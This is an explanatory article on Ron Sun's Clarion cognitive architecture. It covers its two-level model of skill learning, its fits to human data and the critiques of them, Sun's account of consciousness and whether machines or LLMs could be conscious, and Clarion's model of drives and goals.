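# Ron Sun on cognitive architectures, machine consciousness and machine ethics

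## Who is Ron Sun, and how does his model of the mind work?

Ron Sun is a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, best known for Clarion, a computer model of the whole human mind that he has developed since the 1990s. Clarion builds on psychologists' distinction between implicit and explicit mental processes. Implicit processes are ones people cannot readily inspect or describe, such as how a practised cyclist keeps a bicycle upright. Explicit processes are ones people can report, such as the steps they take when following assembly instructions. Theories based on this distinction are called dual-process theories. In Sun's version, most of what people do involves both kinds of process, each kind contributes to the other's learning, and people often acquire a skill before the rules that describe it. He has extended the idea to consciousness, motives, moral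 judgment, simulated societies and, since 2024, large language models (LLMs), the text-trained neural networks behind today's chatbots.

According to Wikipedia's *Ron Sun*, Sun completed his doctoral thesis at Brandeis University in 1992 and worked at the University of Missouri before Rensselaer. He was at the University of Alabama in the late 1990s. He won the David Marr Award in 1991 for a conference paper on rule-based reasoning in neural networks, the Hebb Award in 2008, and a Leadership and Vision Award from the International Neural Network Society in 2013. In 1999 he co-wrote the editorial that opened the first issue of the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*. According to his homepage, he also edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Computational Psychology* (2008) and the two-volume *Cambridge Handbook of Computational Cognitive Sciences* (2023).

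### Why model a whole mind

Clarion is a type of program called a cognitive architecture. Sun, Helie and Wilson, in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, define one as a "broadly-scoped, domain-generic computational cognitive model" of the mind's essential structure and processes. They compare it to the architecture of a building, because it sets the main divisions and how they connect. Researchers then work within it on particular tasks, such as recalling a word list or steering a vehicle. Writing the theory as a program forces researchers to specify steps that a verbal theory could leave vague, because a program with a missing step will not run. They can then compare the program's choices, errors and learning curves with those of people doing the same task.

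A program could do all that without resembling a human mind inside. Sun wants the resemblance partly because of an engineering problem. Neural networks learn well from examples but have trouble with abstraction, extrapolation and explanation, which symbols and rules handle well. In the early 1990s several groups began combining the two in hybrid systems, and in 1994 Sun and Lawrence Bookman edited the first book on the subject. It covered many designs. Some researchers gave each node of a network the meaning of one symbol, some spread symbols across patterns of many nodes, and others connected separate neural and symbolic modules or put networks inside a symbolic framework. Engineering alone gave no clear reason to choose one design over the others. In *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models*, Sun later described many of these combinations as ad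 hoc. He argues that the human mind supplies the missing principle, because it is a hybrid that works and psychology has evidence about how it is put together. He adds that people may find a system modeled on the human mind easier to understand and communicate with.

The argument is stronger for psychology than for engineering, because a division of labour that suits a brain may not suit a computer. Sun partly concedes this, accepting that psychological realism may not matter to people who care only about short-term applications.

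### Two levels and four subsystems

Sun's early hybrid model, CONSYDERR, combined rules with similarity to model everyday commonsense reasoning, and it led to his 1994 book *Integrating Rules and Connectionism for Robust Commonsense Reasoning*. Suppose someone knows that guitars need regular tuning but has never thought about mandolins. A system made only of rules would have no answer for mandolins, because no rule mentions them. CONSYDERR's top level has one node per concept and a link from "guitar" to "needs tuning", while its bottom level represents each concept as a set of features. Suppose "guitar" has five features (strings, frets, a neck, a wooden body, a large size) and "mandolin" shares the first four. Activating "mandolin" switches on its features, and the four shared ones pass activation up to "guitar" at four-fifths strength. The tuning rule then fires at that reduced strength,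 giving the answer "probably". For an instrument that shared only one feature with the guitar, the rule would fire much more weakly.

In the 1994 book, Sun extended this design to the mind. He proposed that the two levels hold largely overlapping knowledge but encode it differently, one in symbols and the other in patterns across many small units. He later called this the dual representation hypothesis. The companion synergy hypothesis is that the two levels work better together than either would alone, which would explain why a mind has both.

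Sun distinguishes the levels by how accessible their contents are, not by their speed, and he later built his account of consciousness on that difference in accessibility. In the best-known dual-process theory, that of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, intuition is fast and automatic and reasoning is slow. Sun objects that intuition can be slow, that people can consciously control it, and that explicit thought can be present from the start rather than arising later to correct a hunch. He holds that implicit processes are generally faster in practised action, but not in reasoning from general knowledge.

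Clarion applies this two-level scheme to four subsystems. The action-centered subsystem selects actions. The non-action-centered subsystem holds general knowledge, and retrieves memories or draws inferences when the action-centered subsystem requires it. The motivational subsystem contains drives, which are basic motives such as hunger or the wish for social approval, and explicit goals arise from them. The metacognitive subsystem regulates the other three by setting goals and rewards, selecting which information to use, and adjusting how much action depends on rules or on intuition.

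A chunk links the two levels. It is a concept with one node at the top level and many at the bottom. In *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, Wilson, Helie and Sun give the example of a large white table with four legs. A single top-level node stands for the table and connects to a bottom-level node for each of these features, which Sun calls microfeatures. Thinking of the table can therefore activate its features, and a familiar set of features can activate the table's node. Because similar things share features, the bottom level represents their similarity without needing a rule that states it.

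### Learning a skill before its rules

Most models of skill learning in the 1990s were top-down. In ACT-R, the architecture of the psychologist John Anderson, a learner typically began with explicit facts or instructions and turned them into fluent skill through practice. In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) cited experiments that did not fit this order well. People had learned to control complicated systems without being able to state the rules they used, and in one study explicit knowledge had grown along with the skill but lagged behind it. Clarion can therefore start learning without any rules.

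The process begins in the bottom level. A neural network receives the current state *x* and gives each possible action *a* a value Q(x, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with distant rewards counting for less. The model chooses an action partly at random, with odds that favour high values. It then observes the reward *r* and the new state *y*, and corrects its estimate by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward:

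Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on future reward, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available in the new state. The expression in square brackets is how much better or worse the action turned out than the old estimate. Because each state's value is used to update the estimate for the state before it, the early moves that made it possible to reach a goal gradually get credit for it.

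The same bracket decides when to write a rule. If it exceeds a threshold, and no existing rule covers the case, the model creates one at the top level: in exactly this state, do *a*. Such a rule is very narrow, so the model goes on to test it. Each time the rule's condition holds and the model performs *a*, the step counts as a positive match (PM) if it passes a similar success test and as a negative match (NM) if it fails. An information-gain measure then compares any two conditions, A and B, that recommend the same action:

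IG(A, B) = log₂ [ (PM(A) + 1) / (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2) ] − log₂ [ (PM(B) + 1) / (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2) ]

Each fraction is close to the condition's success rate. The added 1 and 2 keep one lucky trial from counting as certainty, since one success in one attempt scores 2/3 instead of 1. The model compares every rule with a "match-all" condition that recommends the action in every state. If a rule clearly beats that baseline and would score better with one more value allowed in its condition, the model widens it (generalisation). If a rule does poorly against the baseline and would score better with a value removed, the model narrows it (specialisation). The model deletes any rule so narrow that no state can match it.

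The following numbers are illustrative. A submarine has a mine close ahead and open water to the left. The current value of turning left is 0.40, the turn brings no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state is worth 0.70. With γ = 0.9, the bracket equals 0 + 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 0.40 to just 0.423, but if the threshold for creating a rule is 0.1, the bracket exceeds it and the model adds a whole rule at once, "if a mine is close ahead and the left is clear, turn left." Later the rule has 8 positive and 2 negative matches, a score of 9/12 = 0.75. Turning left regardless of the situation has 20 positives and 30 negatives, a score of 21/52 ≈ 0.40. The information gain is log₂(0.75/0.40), about 0.9, so the rule is doing well. Extending it to mines at medium distance would give 13 positives and 2 negatives, a score of 14/17 ≈ 0.82, so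 the model widens the rule. If the original rule had 2 positive and 8 negative matches, it would score 0.25, worse than turning left regardless. The model would then delete it, because each part of its condition has only one value and narrowing it would leave nothing to match.

The network learns gradually through small corrections, while the top level learns each rule all at once. To choose an action, Clarion can combine the levels' recommendations in a weighted sum. In some versions, the weights depend on each level's recent success. Learning also runs from the top down. When a teacher or manual supplies a rule, the top level uses it to guide behaviour while the network learns from the results, until the skill no longer depends on the rule.

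### Three tests against human data

Sun and his colleagues first tested the scheme on a navigation task from the US Naval Research Laboratory. They reported the design and results in the 1998 paper and published a longer article in *Cognitive Science* in 2001. Participants steered a simulated submarine through 60 randomly placed mines, using seven sonar gauges and gauges for fuel, bearing and range. They had at most 200 steps to reach the target. Standard training was 100 attempts a day for five days. Other groups had to explain their thinking while watching replays of some attempts, or listen for words of a given category while they steered. The experimenters designed these conditions to shift the balance between explicit and implicit processes. For each experiment, they compared ten people with ten runs of the model.

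The distracting task lowered success for both people and the model, and moderate verbalising raised it for both. Too much verbalising hurt people's performance. Those who had to verbalise on 15 of their 25 attempts succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 33% under ordinary verbalisation. Without one participant who reached 60%, the 10% figure falls to roughly 3%. Across the three main conditions, the learning curves of people and the model correlated at between 0.82 and 0.91.

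These matches depend on how the researchers represented each condition. They lowered the thresholds for rule learning to imitate verbalising, lowered them further for excessive verbalising, and raised them for distraction. The theory determines the direction of each change but not its size. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that they could not verify the contributions of the two levels directly. The lack of a significant difference between ten people and ten model runs also does not show that the two learn in the same way. The excessive-verbalising result is the most interesting, because steadily lowering the same thresholds first helps the model and then harms it, as more talking does in people.

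The second test concerns synergy. In *The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning*, Sun, Slusarz and Terry (2005) argued that psychologists should study explicit and implicit learning together. An earlier paper, *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001), gives the settings and scores of a simulation that used human data published by Stanley and colleagues in 1989. Participants ran an imaginary sugar factory by choosing one of 12 workforce levels *W*, and tried to hold production *P* at a target. Production followed P = 2W − P₁ + N, where P₁ is the previous output and N is random noise of at most one level. In another version, a simulated person whose friendliness followed the same formula replaced the factory.

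Control participants received no help, a second group explained their choices after every ten trials, and a third studied 12 correct examples. The last group received a simple rule, to choose the level halfway between current output and the target. This rule is exactly right because substituting it into the formula cancels P₁ and leaves the target plus noise. The scores are the average number of on-target responses in ten trials.

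| Group | Sugar, people | Sugar, Clarion | Person, people | Person, Clarion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Verbalising | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Worked examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

Clarion reproduced the main pattern, in which every form of explicit help improved on the control score. It missed a detail in the person version, where people did best with the simple rule but the model did best with worked examples. The top level in this simulation got its rules by trying formulas from a short list that included the form of the true equation, rather than by extracting them from the network. The result therefore supports the claim that explicit knowledge adds to implicit skill, but gives little support to bottom-up extraction.

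Another simulation in the same paper shows a limit to synergy. In an experiment by Berry and Broadbent, participants had to search for the rule behind a simulated person's behaviour. Searching improved their performance when the behaviour depended on their latest input and worsened it when the behaviour depended on the input before that. Clarion's scores changed in the same directions, but only slightly.

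In 2010 Sébastien Hélie and Sun applied the two levels to creative problem solving in their Explicit-Implicit Interaction theory. They aimed to explain incubation, the benefit of setting a hard problem aside, and insight, the sudden arrival of an answer. On their account, both levels hold versions of the problem and work on it together. The top level uses rules to produce candidate answers while associations spread through the bottom level, and the mind combines the results. If the combined answer is strong enough, it enters awareness and feels sudden, although the work behind it was gradual. Otherwise, it becomes the starting point for another round.

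*Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps* summarises three kinds of experiment whose findings a computer version reproduced. In the two on incubation, people recognised rare words after failing to retrieve them and recalled extra words from a list after a break. The third used a riddle about why a man who asks for a glass of water no longer needs it after seeing a shotgun (the fright cured his hiccups). An earlier model in Hélie and Sun's *Knowledge integration in creative problem solving* also simulated the overshadowing effect, in which putting thoughts into words hinders insight.

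Later experiments support part of this theory. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that unconscious work explains incubation better than intermittent conscious work or the forgetting of bad ideas. But Gilhooly (2017), in *Response*, doubted that dual-process theory helps to explain the effect, because incubation by definition excludes conscious work on the problem, so only unconscious processes should be running. Gilhooly was discussing the standard theory associated with Kahneman, whereas Hélie and Sun's theory gives conscious work a part before and after the break. The three simulations do not settle whether that part improves the explanation of incubation itself.

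### The problem of adjustable parts

All of this evidence shows that Clarion, with suitable settings, behaves as people do. But a model with enough settings can match almost any data, including data from minds that work quite differently. In *Musings on the utility and challenges of cognitive unification*, a review of Sun's 2016 book *Anatomy of the Mind*, the psychologist Ronaldo Vigo (2018) warned that free parameters, the settings a modeller may adjust to fit results, can make a framework look powerful when it is not correct. He wanted to see simulations that fail when they start from assumptions Clarion rejects, and tests on data not used to fit the model. He also found the terms "implicit" and "explicit" loosely defined, and compared an architecture to a chain that is only as good as its weakest link.

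According to Vigo, Sun replies that Clarion does not have unusually many free parameters for a computational model. Vigo answers that what matters is how much freedom the parameters give. Slusarz and Sun offer a better defence, because their method left them little freedom to fit the data. They fixed most settings in advance on the basis of earlier work, and usually changed only one or a few to represent an experimental condition. In the factory study they raised the threshold for deleting rules from 0.15 to 0.35 to represent verbalising, and for the two instructed groups they just wrote the instructions into the top level.

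Even so, their paper illustrates a complaint Vigo takes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, that psychologists tend to estimate their constants afresh in each setting, whereas in physics a constant measured in one setting holds in the next. The factory and the Berry and Broadbent tasks are similar, yet from the first to the second the starting threshold went from 0.15 to 0.1, the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.04 and the momentum, another learning setting, from 0.1 to zero. Keeping the first task's values for the second would have been a harder test.

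Vigo, whose rival theory of concept learning has no free parameters, still judged the book an important contribution and knew of no other book that tried to account for so wide a range of findings with one architecture. Sun discussed the scientific standing of such models in a 2009 article, *Theoretical status of computational cognitive modeling*, and his more recent paper on dual-process theories calls simulation a detailed, mechanistic form of "theoretical interpretation". If he is right, a good fit shows that two interacting levels are enough to produce the behaviour. To show that people actually have these levels, Clarion would also have to predict new results with its settings already fixed, and do so better than a one-level model.

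## What does Sun think consciousness is, and could a machine have it?

Sun holds that conscious and unconscious mental processes differ in how they represent information, and he uses Clarion's two levels to model the difference. His *List of Publications on Consciousness* covers papers from 1997 to 2007, so most of his writing on the subject predates large language models. The theory offers a mechanism for why people can report only some of what they know. It is less clear that it explains why conscious states feel like anything, and the case for conscious machines depends heavily on explaining that.

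### Why people can report only some of what they know

In *Learning, action, and consciousness* (1997), Sun based the distinction between conscious and unconscious on experiments in explicit and implicit learning, and on the different knowledge each produces. In *Accounting for the computational basis of consciousness* (1999), he traced the distinction to the form of knowledge at Clarion's two levels, which is symbolic at the top and distributed across many shared units at the bottom. Other processes can use a symbol directly because it keeps its meaning wherever it occurs, whereas a distributed pattern has no separate part for them to pick out and name.

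A driver might learn to correct a skid without ever hearing the rule for it. The numbers here are invented, and a real network would have many more units.

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear of the car slides left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hard braking in a straight line | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gentle bend to the left | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Every value in the skid row also occurs in a situation with no skid, so no single unit means "skid" and only the combination of values is distinctive. That combination gives "steer left" the highest value of the available actions, and the driver turns the wheel in time. If a passenger asks how, the driver can't say. The connection weights that turn the pattern into an action are no easier to read. McClelland and Cleeremans make a related point in *Consciousness and Connectionist Models*, that other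 parts of a network cannot inspect the weights directly.

Suppose Clarion extracts the rule "if the rear slides left, steer left" from this skill. The top level then has one node for the condition, one for the action and a link between them. The driver can state the rule, teach it, or see that it doesn't cover braking. The bottom level still controls when and how far the wheel turns, which is as hard to describe as before.

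Blindsight is a more extreme case of the same split. Selvi Elif Gök (2009) explains in *Modeling Consciousness* that people with damage to the visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet answer questions about objects there correctly more often than they would by chance. Information can therefore guide behaviour without becoming reportable, as Sun's account requires. But blindsight does not show that the reportable information is symbolic and the rest distributed. Sun's evidence for that is Clarion's fit to data on learning, which has the weaknesses already described.

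### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. The skid example concerns access. It explains why the driver can report the rule but not the wheel angle, and the explanation would work equally well if the driver felt nothing.

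Sun also means his theory to explain the felt difference between conscious and unconscious processes. In a 2001 article, *Computation, reduction, and teleology of consciousness*, he argued that this difference can be reduced to a difference in mechanism, namely that between symbolic and distributed representation. He kept to this view in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), where he bases his dual-process theory outwardly on differences in behaviour and first-person experience, and inwardly on differences in representation and processing.

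The "teleology" in the 2001 title refers to the purpose of consciousness, which Sun says is the synergy between the two levels. This synergy is a good reason for a mind to have explicit rules, but a weaker reason for those rules to come with conscious experience, since a system that had the rules and felt nothing would learn just as fast.

Gök's thesis gives a useful measure of how much is left to explain. From the lists of three philosophers, Gök compiled six features that any theory of consciousness should cover:

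- the difference between conscious and unconscious states
- the availability of conscious content to the whole system
- direct knowledge of that content
- qualia, the raw feels of experience
- the unity of experience across the senses
- the subject's point of view

Sun's two levels, one using symbols and the other patterns, address the difference between conscious and unconscious processes and the availability of conscious information. His metacognitive subsystem might contribute to direct knowledge of one's own mental states. The contrast between symbols and patterns provides no comparable mechanism for qualia, unity or a point of view.

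### Clarion among models of consciousness

In *Computational models of consciousness* (2007), Sun and the computer scientist Stan Franklin surveyed rival models. They mainly distinguish two-system views, in which conscious and unconscious processing belong to different systems, from one-system views, in which a single system does both. Clarion is a two-system model. *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (1999), by the philosophers O'Brien and Opie, is a clear example of a one-system view. It identifies experience with stable patterns of activity in the brain's neural networks, while knowledge stored in the connections remains unconscious. On this theory, the driver's distributed pattern could itself be an experience if it was stable, whereas Sun treats the same pattern as unconscious.

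Franklin's own model, IDA, also differs from Clarion in what makes information conscious. IDA is a program written for the US Navy to find sailors their next postings, and it implements global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Gamez (2008) explains in *Progress in machine consciousness* that, in this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to place information in a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to all the other processes. If a sailor's email mentions a sick parent in Norfolk and that item wins the competition, the processes that search for jobs, check Navy policy and draft replies can all respond to it. If the item loses, it stays unconscious, although its form has not changed.

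Atkinson, Thomas and Cleeremans (2000) sort theories of consciousness by whether a special kind of representation or a special kind of process makes a content conscious. Clarion belongs to the first group and IDA to the second. In Clarion, the sailor's wish becomes explicit once a top-level chunk represents it. In IDA, it becomes conscious, in the functional sense, once the system broadcasts it. A vivid image that every process can use but no symbol captures is therefore conscious under workspace theory but not under Sun's criterion, taken strictly.

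In *Criteria for an effective theory of consciousness and some preliminary attempts* (2004), Sun and the engineer L. Andrew Coward propose a standard for choosing between such theories. They start from physics, where a rigorous theory is a hierarchy of descriptions. Physicists can, for example, derive the relation between a gas's temperature and pressure from the motion of molecules, which are simpler and of fewer kinds than the things they explain. They argue that a theory of consciousness should likewise first spell out the causal relationships implied by the definitions of access and phenomenal consciousness, then derive them from relationships in perception, memory and skill learning, and eventually from physiology and neurons.

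Clarion supplies part of the middle of this hierarchy. It connects a person's report to rules and the rules to a network, but the network's units are not neurons. Gök also notes that Coward and Sun (2004) and Sun and Franklin (2007) worked from Block's list of kinds of consciousness, and that their evaluations understandably favour their own models. A more important limit is that the standard itself covers phenomenal consciousness only through its causal relationships. Even if a theory met it in full, a critic could still ask why those relationships come with feeling.

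### From Clarion to a conscious machine

Sun's theory suggests a short argument for machine consciousness:

1. Conscious processes differ from unconscious ones in their kind of representation and processing.
2. A machine can have the kind found in conscious processes.
3. So a machine could be conscious.

Sun makes the claim about representation in all the papers from 1997 to 2001. He is also committed to the claim about machines because of how he built Clarion. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), he describes its top level as carrying out "explicit (roughly, conscious, deliberative) processes", and he implements that level in symbols. But he does not draw that conclusion himself, and in 1997 he wrote only that hybrid networks approximate characteristics of human consciousness "in a qualitative manner". In their chapter, Sun and Franklin observe that researchers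 in machine consciousness generally assume mechanistic explanations to be both sufficient and necessary. Even on that assumption, explaining consciousness is different from producing it. Gamez gives the example of a program that models the price of gold without containing any gold.

Sun has good reason to stop there, because the argument is not valid as it stands. His theory concerns which processes are conscious in a being that is already conscious. In a house with power, the position of a switch explains why one room is lit and the next is dark, but it does not follow that flipping a switch will light a house with no power. To reach the conclusion, Sun would need to add that accessible symbols are enough to make any system conscious. That is very hard to accept, because it implies that the simulated submarine of the 1990s, which had explicit rules about mines, was already conscious. It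 is more natural to read "roughly, conscious" as meaning that the top level models what is conscious in people. Gamez's survey separates machines that reproduce the cognitive characteristics or architecture of consciousness from machines that have experiences, and on this reading Clarion belongs in the first group.

Sun is much more definite about LLMs. In the *Roles of LLMs* paper, he lists the traits of human intuition beside those of LLMs to show how well they match. He describes intuition as "implicit (not conscious)" and LLMs as "not conscious". He calls the LLM traits "self-evident (and/or already extensively discussed in the literature)" and gives no separate argument that LLMs are not conscious. He uses that claim as a premise in arguing that LLMs resemble intuition, so the resemblance cannot be evidence for it.

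His theory does offer a reason, though he does not spell it out there. LLMs compute with distributed representations, which he associates with unconscious processing. But in the same paper, Sun argues that a system with a reasonably broad range of intuitive behaviour probably has intuition itself, not just an imitation of it. Someone could apply the same reasoning to consciousness. Gamez reports a similar argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that once robots reproduce most human behaviour, we will have to credit them with experience because behaviour is our only guide. Sun could answer that consciousness, unlike intuition, needs an explicit level, but he would then have to say what counts as such a level.

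Many newer language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The words are discrete symbols that the model can use in later steps, which resembles the access that Sun's theory requires. But the model converts each word back into a distributed pattern to use it, and no separate set of rules governs the steps. Such a system's representations are therefore partly explicit, while its processing is still implicit. Sun's theory requires both to be of the right kind, so it doesn't clearly settle whether such a system is conscious.

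The proposed system Clarion_L puts LLMs at the bottom level of Clarion and keeps symbols and rules at the top, so by Sun's definition it has explicit processes. He does not say whether it would be conscious. If LLMs fail to be conscious only because they lack an explicit level, Clarion_L should be conscious. If it is not, LLMs must also lack something else that the theory does not specify.

### Is access enough for experience?

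The best-known objection to theories like Sun's comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (1995) grants that science can explain access and reportability, because to do so "we need only specify the mechanism" that retrieves information about internal states and makes it available. The hard problem is why performing these functions "is accompanied by experience" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*). Clarion is a mechanism of this kind, so someone could understand every step from the skid to the spoken rule and still not know why the driver feels alarm or anything else.

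O'Brien and Opie (1997), in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, also object that theories that explain experience by special computational processes seem to reverse cause and effect. We ordinarily suppose that a person complains of a pain because it hurts. These theories make experience consist of the effects of information processing, so the hurting would just be the information's availability for complaint.

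Sun's best reply, implicit in his work with Coward, is that experience has causes and effects, and a theory that derived all of them from simpler processes would explain consciousness as physics explained heat. Demanding more would hold the study of consciousness to a standard that no other science meets. The reply works if experience consists entirely of causal relationships, which Chalmers denies. Clarion's results don't bear on this dispute, since both sides would expect the same learning curves. The objection leaves Sun's narrower claim about access intact, and that is the part of his view that his experiments can test.

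### Are symbols the right dividing line?

Someone who accepts that consciousness is a matter of access may still doubt that it depends on symbols. Faces are a problem for the theory. Sun cites learning faces as a case of implicit learning, and people are indeed poor at saying how they recognise one. But they see the face consciously, in far more detail than any set of labels could convey. Sun could answer that a top-level node for the face is conscious and activates the features beneath it. The detail in the experience would then come from the distributed level, which his theory treats as unconscious.

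Language raises the opposite problem. In the *Roles of LLMs* paper, Sun says that producing language is largely implicit yet requires symbolic processing. So using symbols does not guarantee consciousness. He might reply that a distributed network can do limited symbolic work without containing separate symbols, and that his criterion applies to the form of the representation, not the task. That reply would be consistent, but it weakens the evidence, because nobody can then infer from a person's rule-governed performance which kind of representation produced it.

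Explicit knowledge is also unconscious most of the time. A person who knows the capital of France is not thinking of Paris all day. Its symbolic form makes the fact available, but some further process has to bring it to mind. Sun's theory of creative problem solving with Hélie already includes such a process, in which an answer must be strong enough to enter awareness. Once strength matters as well as form, Sun's view moves closer to the one-system theories he contrasts with it.

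A last difficulty is that very simple systems can satisfy the criterion. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2020), Adrien Doerig and colleagues propose, among other tests, checking what a theory implies about very small networks. A program with one node for "mine ahead" and another for "turn left" has accessible symbols, but few people would call it conscious. Sun can avoid this result by treating accessible symbols as necessary but not sufficient, or by also requiring drives, goals, memory and self-monitoring. Both replies are reasonable, but they make his account a theory of one ingredient of consciousness rather than a theory of what consciousness is.

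### Where Sun stands among current views

Researchers have not agreed on a rival to Sun's account that could settle whether a machine could be conscious. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, still describe the biophysical basis of consciousness as "a substantial challenge". The same year, the Cogitate Consortium published experiments testing global workspace theory against integrated information theory, and the results went against some predictions of each.

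The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a sceptical conclusion in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). He accepts that conscious AI may be impossible in the near term, but denies that this is obvious. Part of his argument is sociological. Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that fairly straightforward additions could make a machine conscious. If a prominent expert holds that view, even people who think it is false can't call it self-evidently false.

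Others doubt that any program could be enough for consciousness. In a January 2026 interview on Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll introduced Ned Block's recent article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which takes seriously the possibility that experience needs something like our physiology, though perhaps in a different chemistry. Sun's criterion is computational, so it gives him no such reason to exclude silicon. He is closer to the workspace theorists on what a conscious machine could be made of, but stricter about the form its information must take. An LLM that broadcast its contents throughout the system might satisfy a workspace theorist, but Sun would still require an explicit level.

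## How does Sun explain motives, moral judgment and social behaviour?

Sun divides motives, like the rest of Clarion, into two levels. He puts drives in the bottom level because people feel them without being able to trace how they arise, and goals in the top level because people can usually state them. He treats drives as more basic, and derives goals, personality and moral judgment from them. He has also put Clarion agents into simulated organisations to find out how much a group's behaviour depends on the minds of its members. Since 2024 he has argued that human-like drives would help AI systems respect human values, though there is much less evidence for this claim.

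### How a situation becomes a goal

Sun (2009), in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, distinguishes primary drives from derived ones, which people acquire while satisfying the primary ones. Wilson, Helie and Sun list the main drives in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, drawing on earlier catalogues of human needs, notably that of the psychologist Henry Murray (1938).

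| Kind of drive | Examples |
|---|---|
| Primary, mostly bodily | food, water, sleep, avoiding danger, reproduction |
| Primary, mostly social | affiliation, power, achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (the wish to be like others), fairness, honour (the wish to follow social norms and avoid blame), nurturance, conservation, curiosity |
| Derived | wants that come from conditioning or from instructions |

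A situation activates several drives at once. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, give the strength *ds* of a drive *d* as

ds_d = stimulus_d × deficit_d

The stimulus is how relevant the situation is to the drive, and the deficit is how strongly a given person tends to feel it. The drive's strength is the product of the two, so it is zero if either is zero. Wilson and colleagues used an older version that avoids this. Their sample formula for affiliation is 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20, so a person wants some company even when nothing prompts it. For food, they set a minimum value for the stimulus, so that a hungry person looks for a meal even when none is in sight.

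The metacognitive subsystem then turns the drives into one goal. Each possible goal *g* gets a strength *gs*, which adds up the drives it would serve:

gs_g = Σ_d relevance_(d→g) × ds_d

The model picks a goal at random, with odds that favour the stronger ones:

p(g) = e^(gs_g / τ) / Σ_h e^(gs_h / τ)

The sum in the denominator covers every available goal *h*. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is, and at a low temperature the agent nearly always chooses the strongest goal. Wilson and colleagues also give the current goal a bonus, which stops the agent from flipping between two goals of similar strength.

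The chosen goal and the situation go to the action-centered subsystem, which selects an action using its rules and its network. The metacognitive subsystem then estimates how far the new situation satisfies the active drives. That estimate is the reward *r* in the Q-learning formula, so the agent produces its own reward. Wilson and colleagues present this as a solution to a basic problem with learning from reward: the natural world changes, but it contains no reward values.

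The numbers in this example are illustrative. Ana and Ben are in a meeting, and each notices an error in a colleague's figures. Both have a stimulus of 0.8 for achievement and 0.6 for affiliation, but their deficits differ. Correcting the error at once has a relevance of 0.9 to achievement and 0.1 to affiliation. Mentioning it afterwards has a relevance of 0.3 to achievement and 0.8 to affiliation. The temperature is 0.1.

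| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement drive | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Affiliation drive | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Strength of "correct it now" | 0.414 | 0.672 |
| Strength of "mention it afterwards" | 0.552 | 0.408 |
| Chance of correcting it now | 20% | 93% |

Suppose both wait, and the colleague's thanks satisfy affiliation to a degree of 0.9 and achievement to 0.2. Weighting each figure by the strength of that drive in each person gives Ana a reward of 0.566 and Ben 0.36. Ana therefore learns to be tactful more strongly than Ben does from the same outcome.

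### Personality and self-control

Sun explains personality by differences in people's deficits, which stay fairly stable from one situation to the next. Ana and Ben differ only in these deficits. Sun and Wilson (2014), in *Roles of implicit processes*, argue that a person's characteristic patterns of behaviour may rest on instincts, which arise from basic motives and need little explicit thought. The theory explains why someone can be consistent without behaving identically everywhere. Ana, for example, would speak up at once in a setting where nothing triggered her affiliation motive. But a modeller who infers Ben's achievement deficit from his bluntness cannot then use it to explain the bluntness. The modeller must measure the deficits separately, for example with a questionnaire, before the theory can predict anything about a particular person.

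Drives also affect how much deliberate control people exert. In Gomez and Sun's model, control is worthwhile as long as the value of reaching the goal outweighs the effort. With their settings, an achievement drive of 0.7 and a goal that satisfies it to a degree of 0.9 give a value of 0.63, far above the 0.16 assigned to effort. Working on the task gradually satisfies the drive and so weakens it. Once the drive drops below about 0.18, the value no longer outweighs the effort, and the agent does better to act on habit.

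Gomez and Sun applied this to an experiment by Brandon Schmeichel (2007), in which some participants had to ignore distracting words during a video before everyone took one of two memory tests. Those who had ignored the words scored lower on both tests (32.9 against 34.7 on one, 34.9 against 38.3 on the other). The model produced the same ordering because Gomez and Sun had made the achievement drive fade faster in that group. They did not attempt a quantitative fit, and they report that the human differences were not statistically significant. The simulation shows how fading motivation could look like exhausted willpower, but it is weak evidence that this happens in people.

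### Moral judgment without a fight between emotion and reason

Sun had connected morality with motives by 2013, when his *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks* reviewed computational models of moral judgment that use Clarion. *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) compared a model based on motives with one based on a conflict between emotion and reason.

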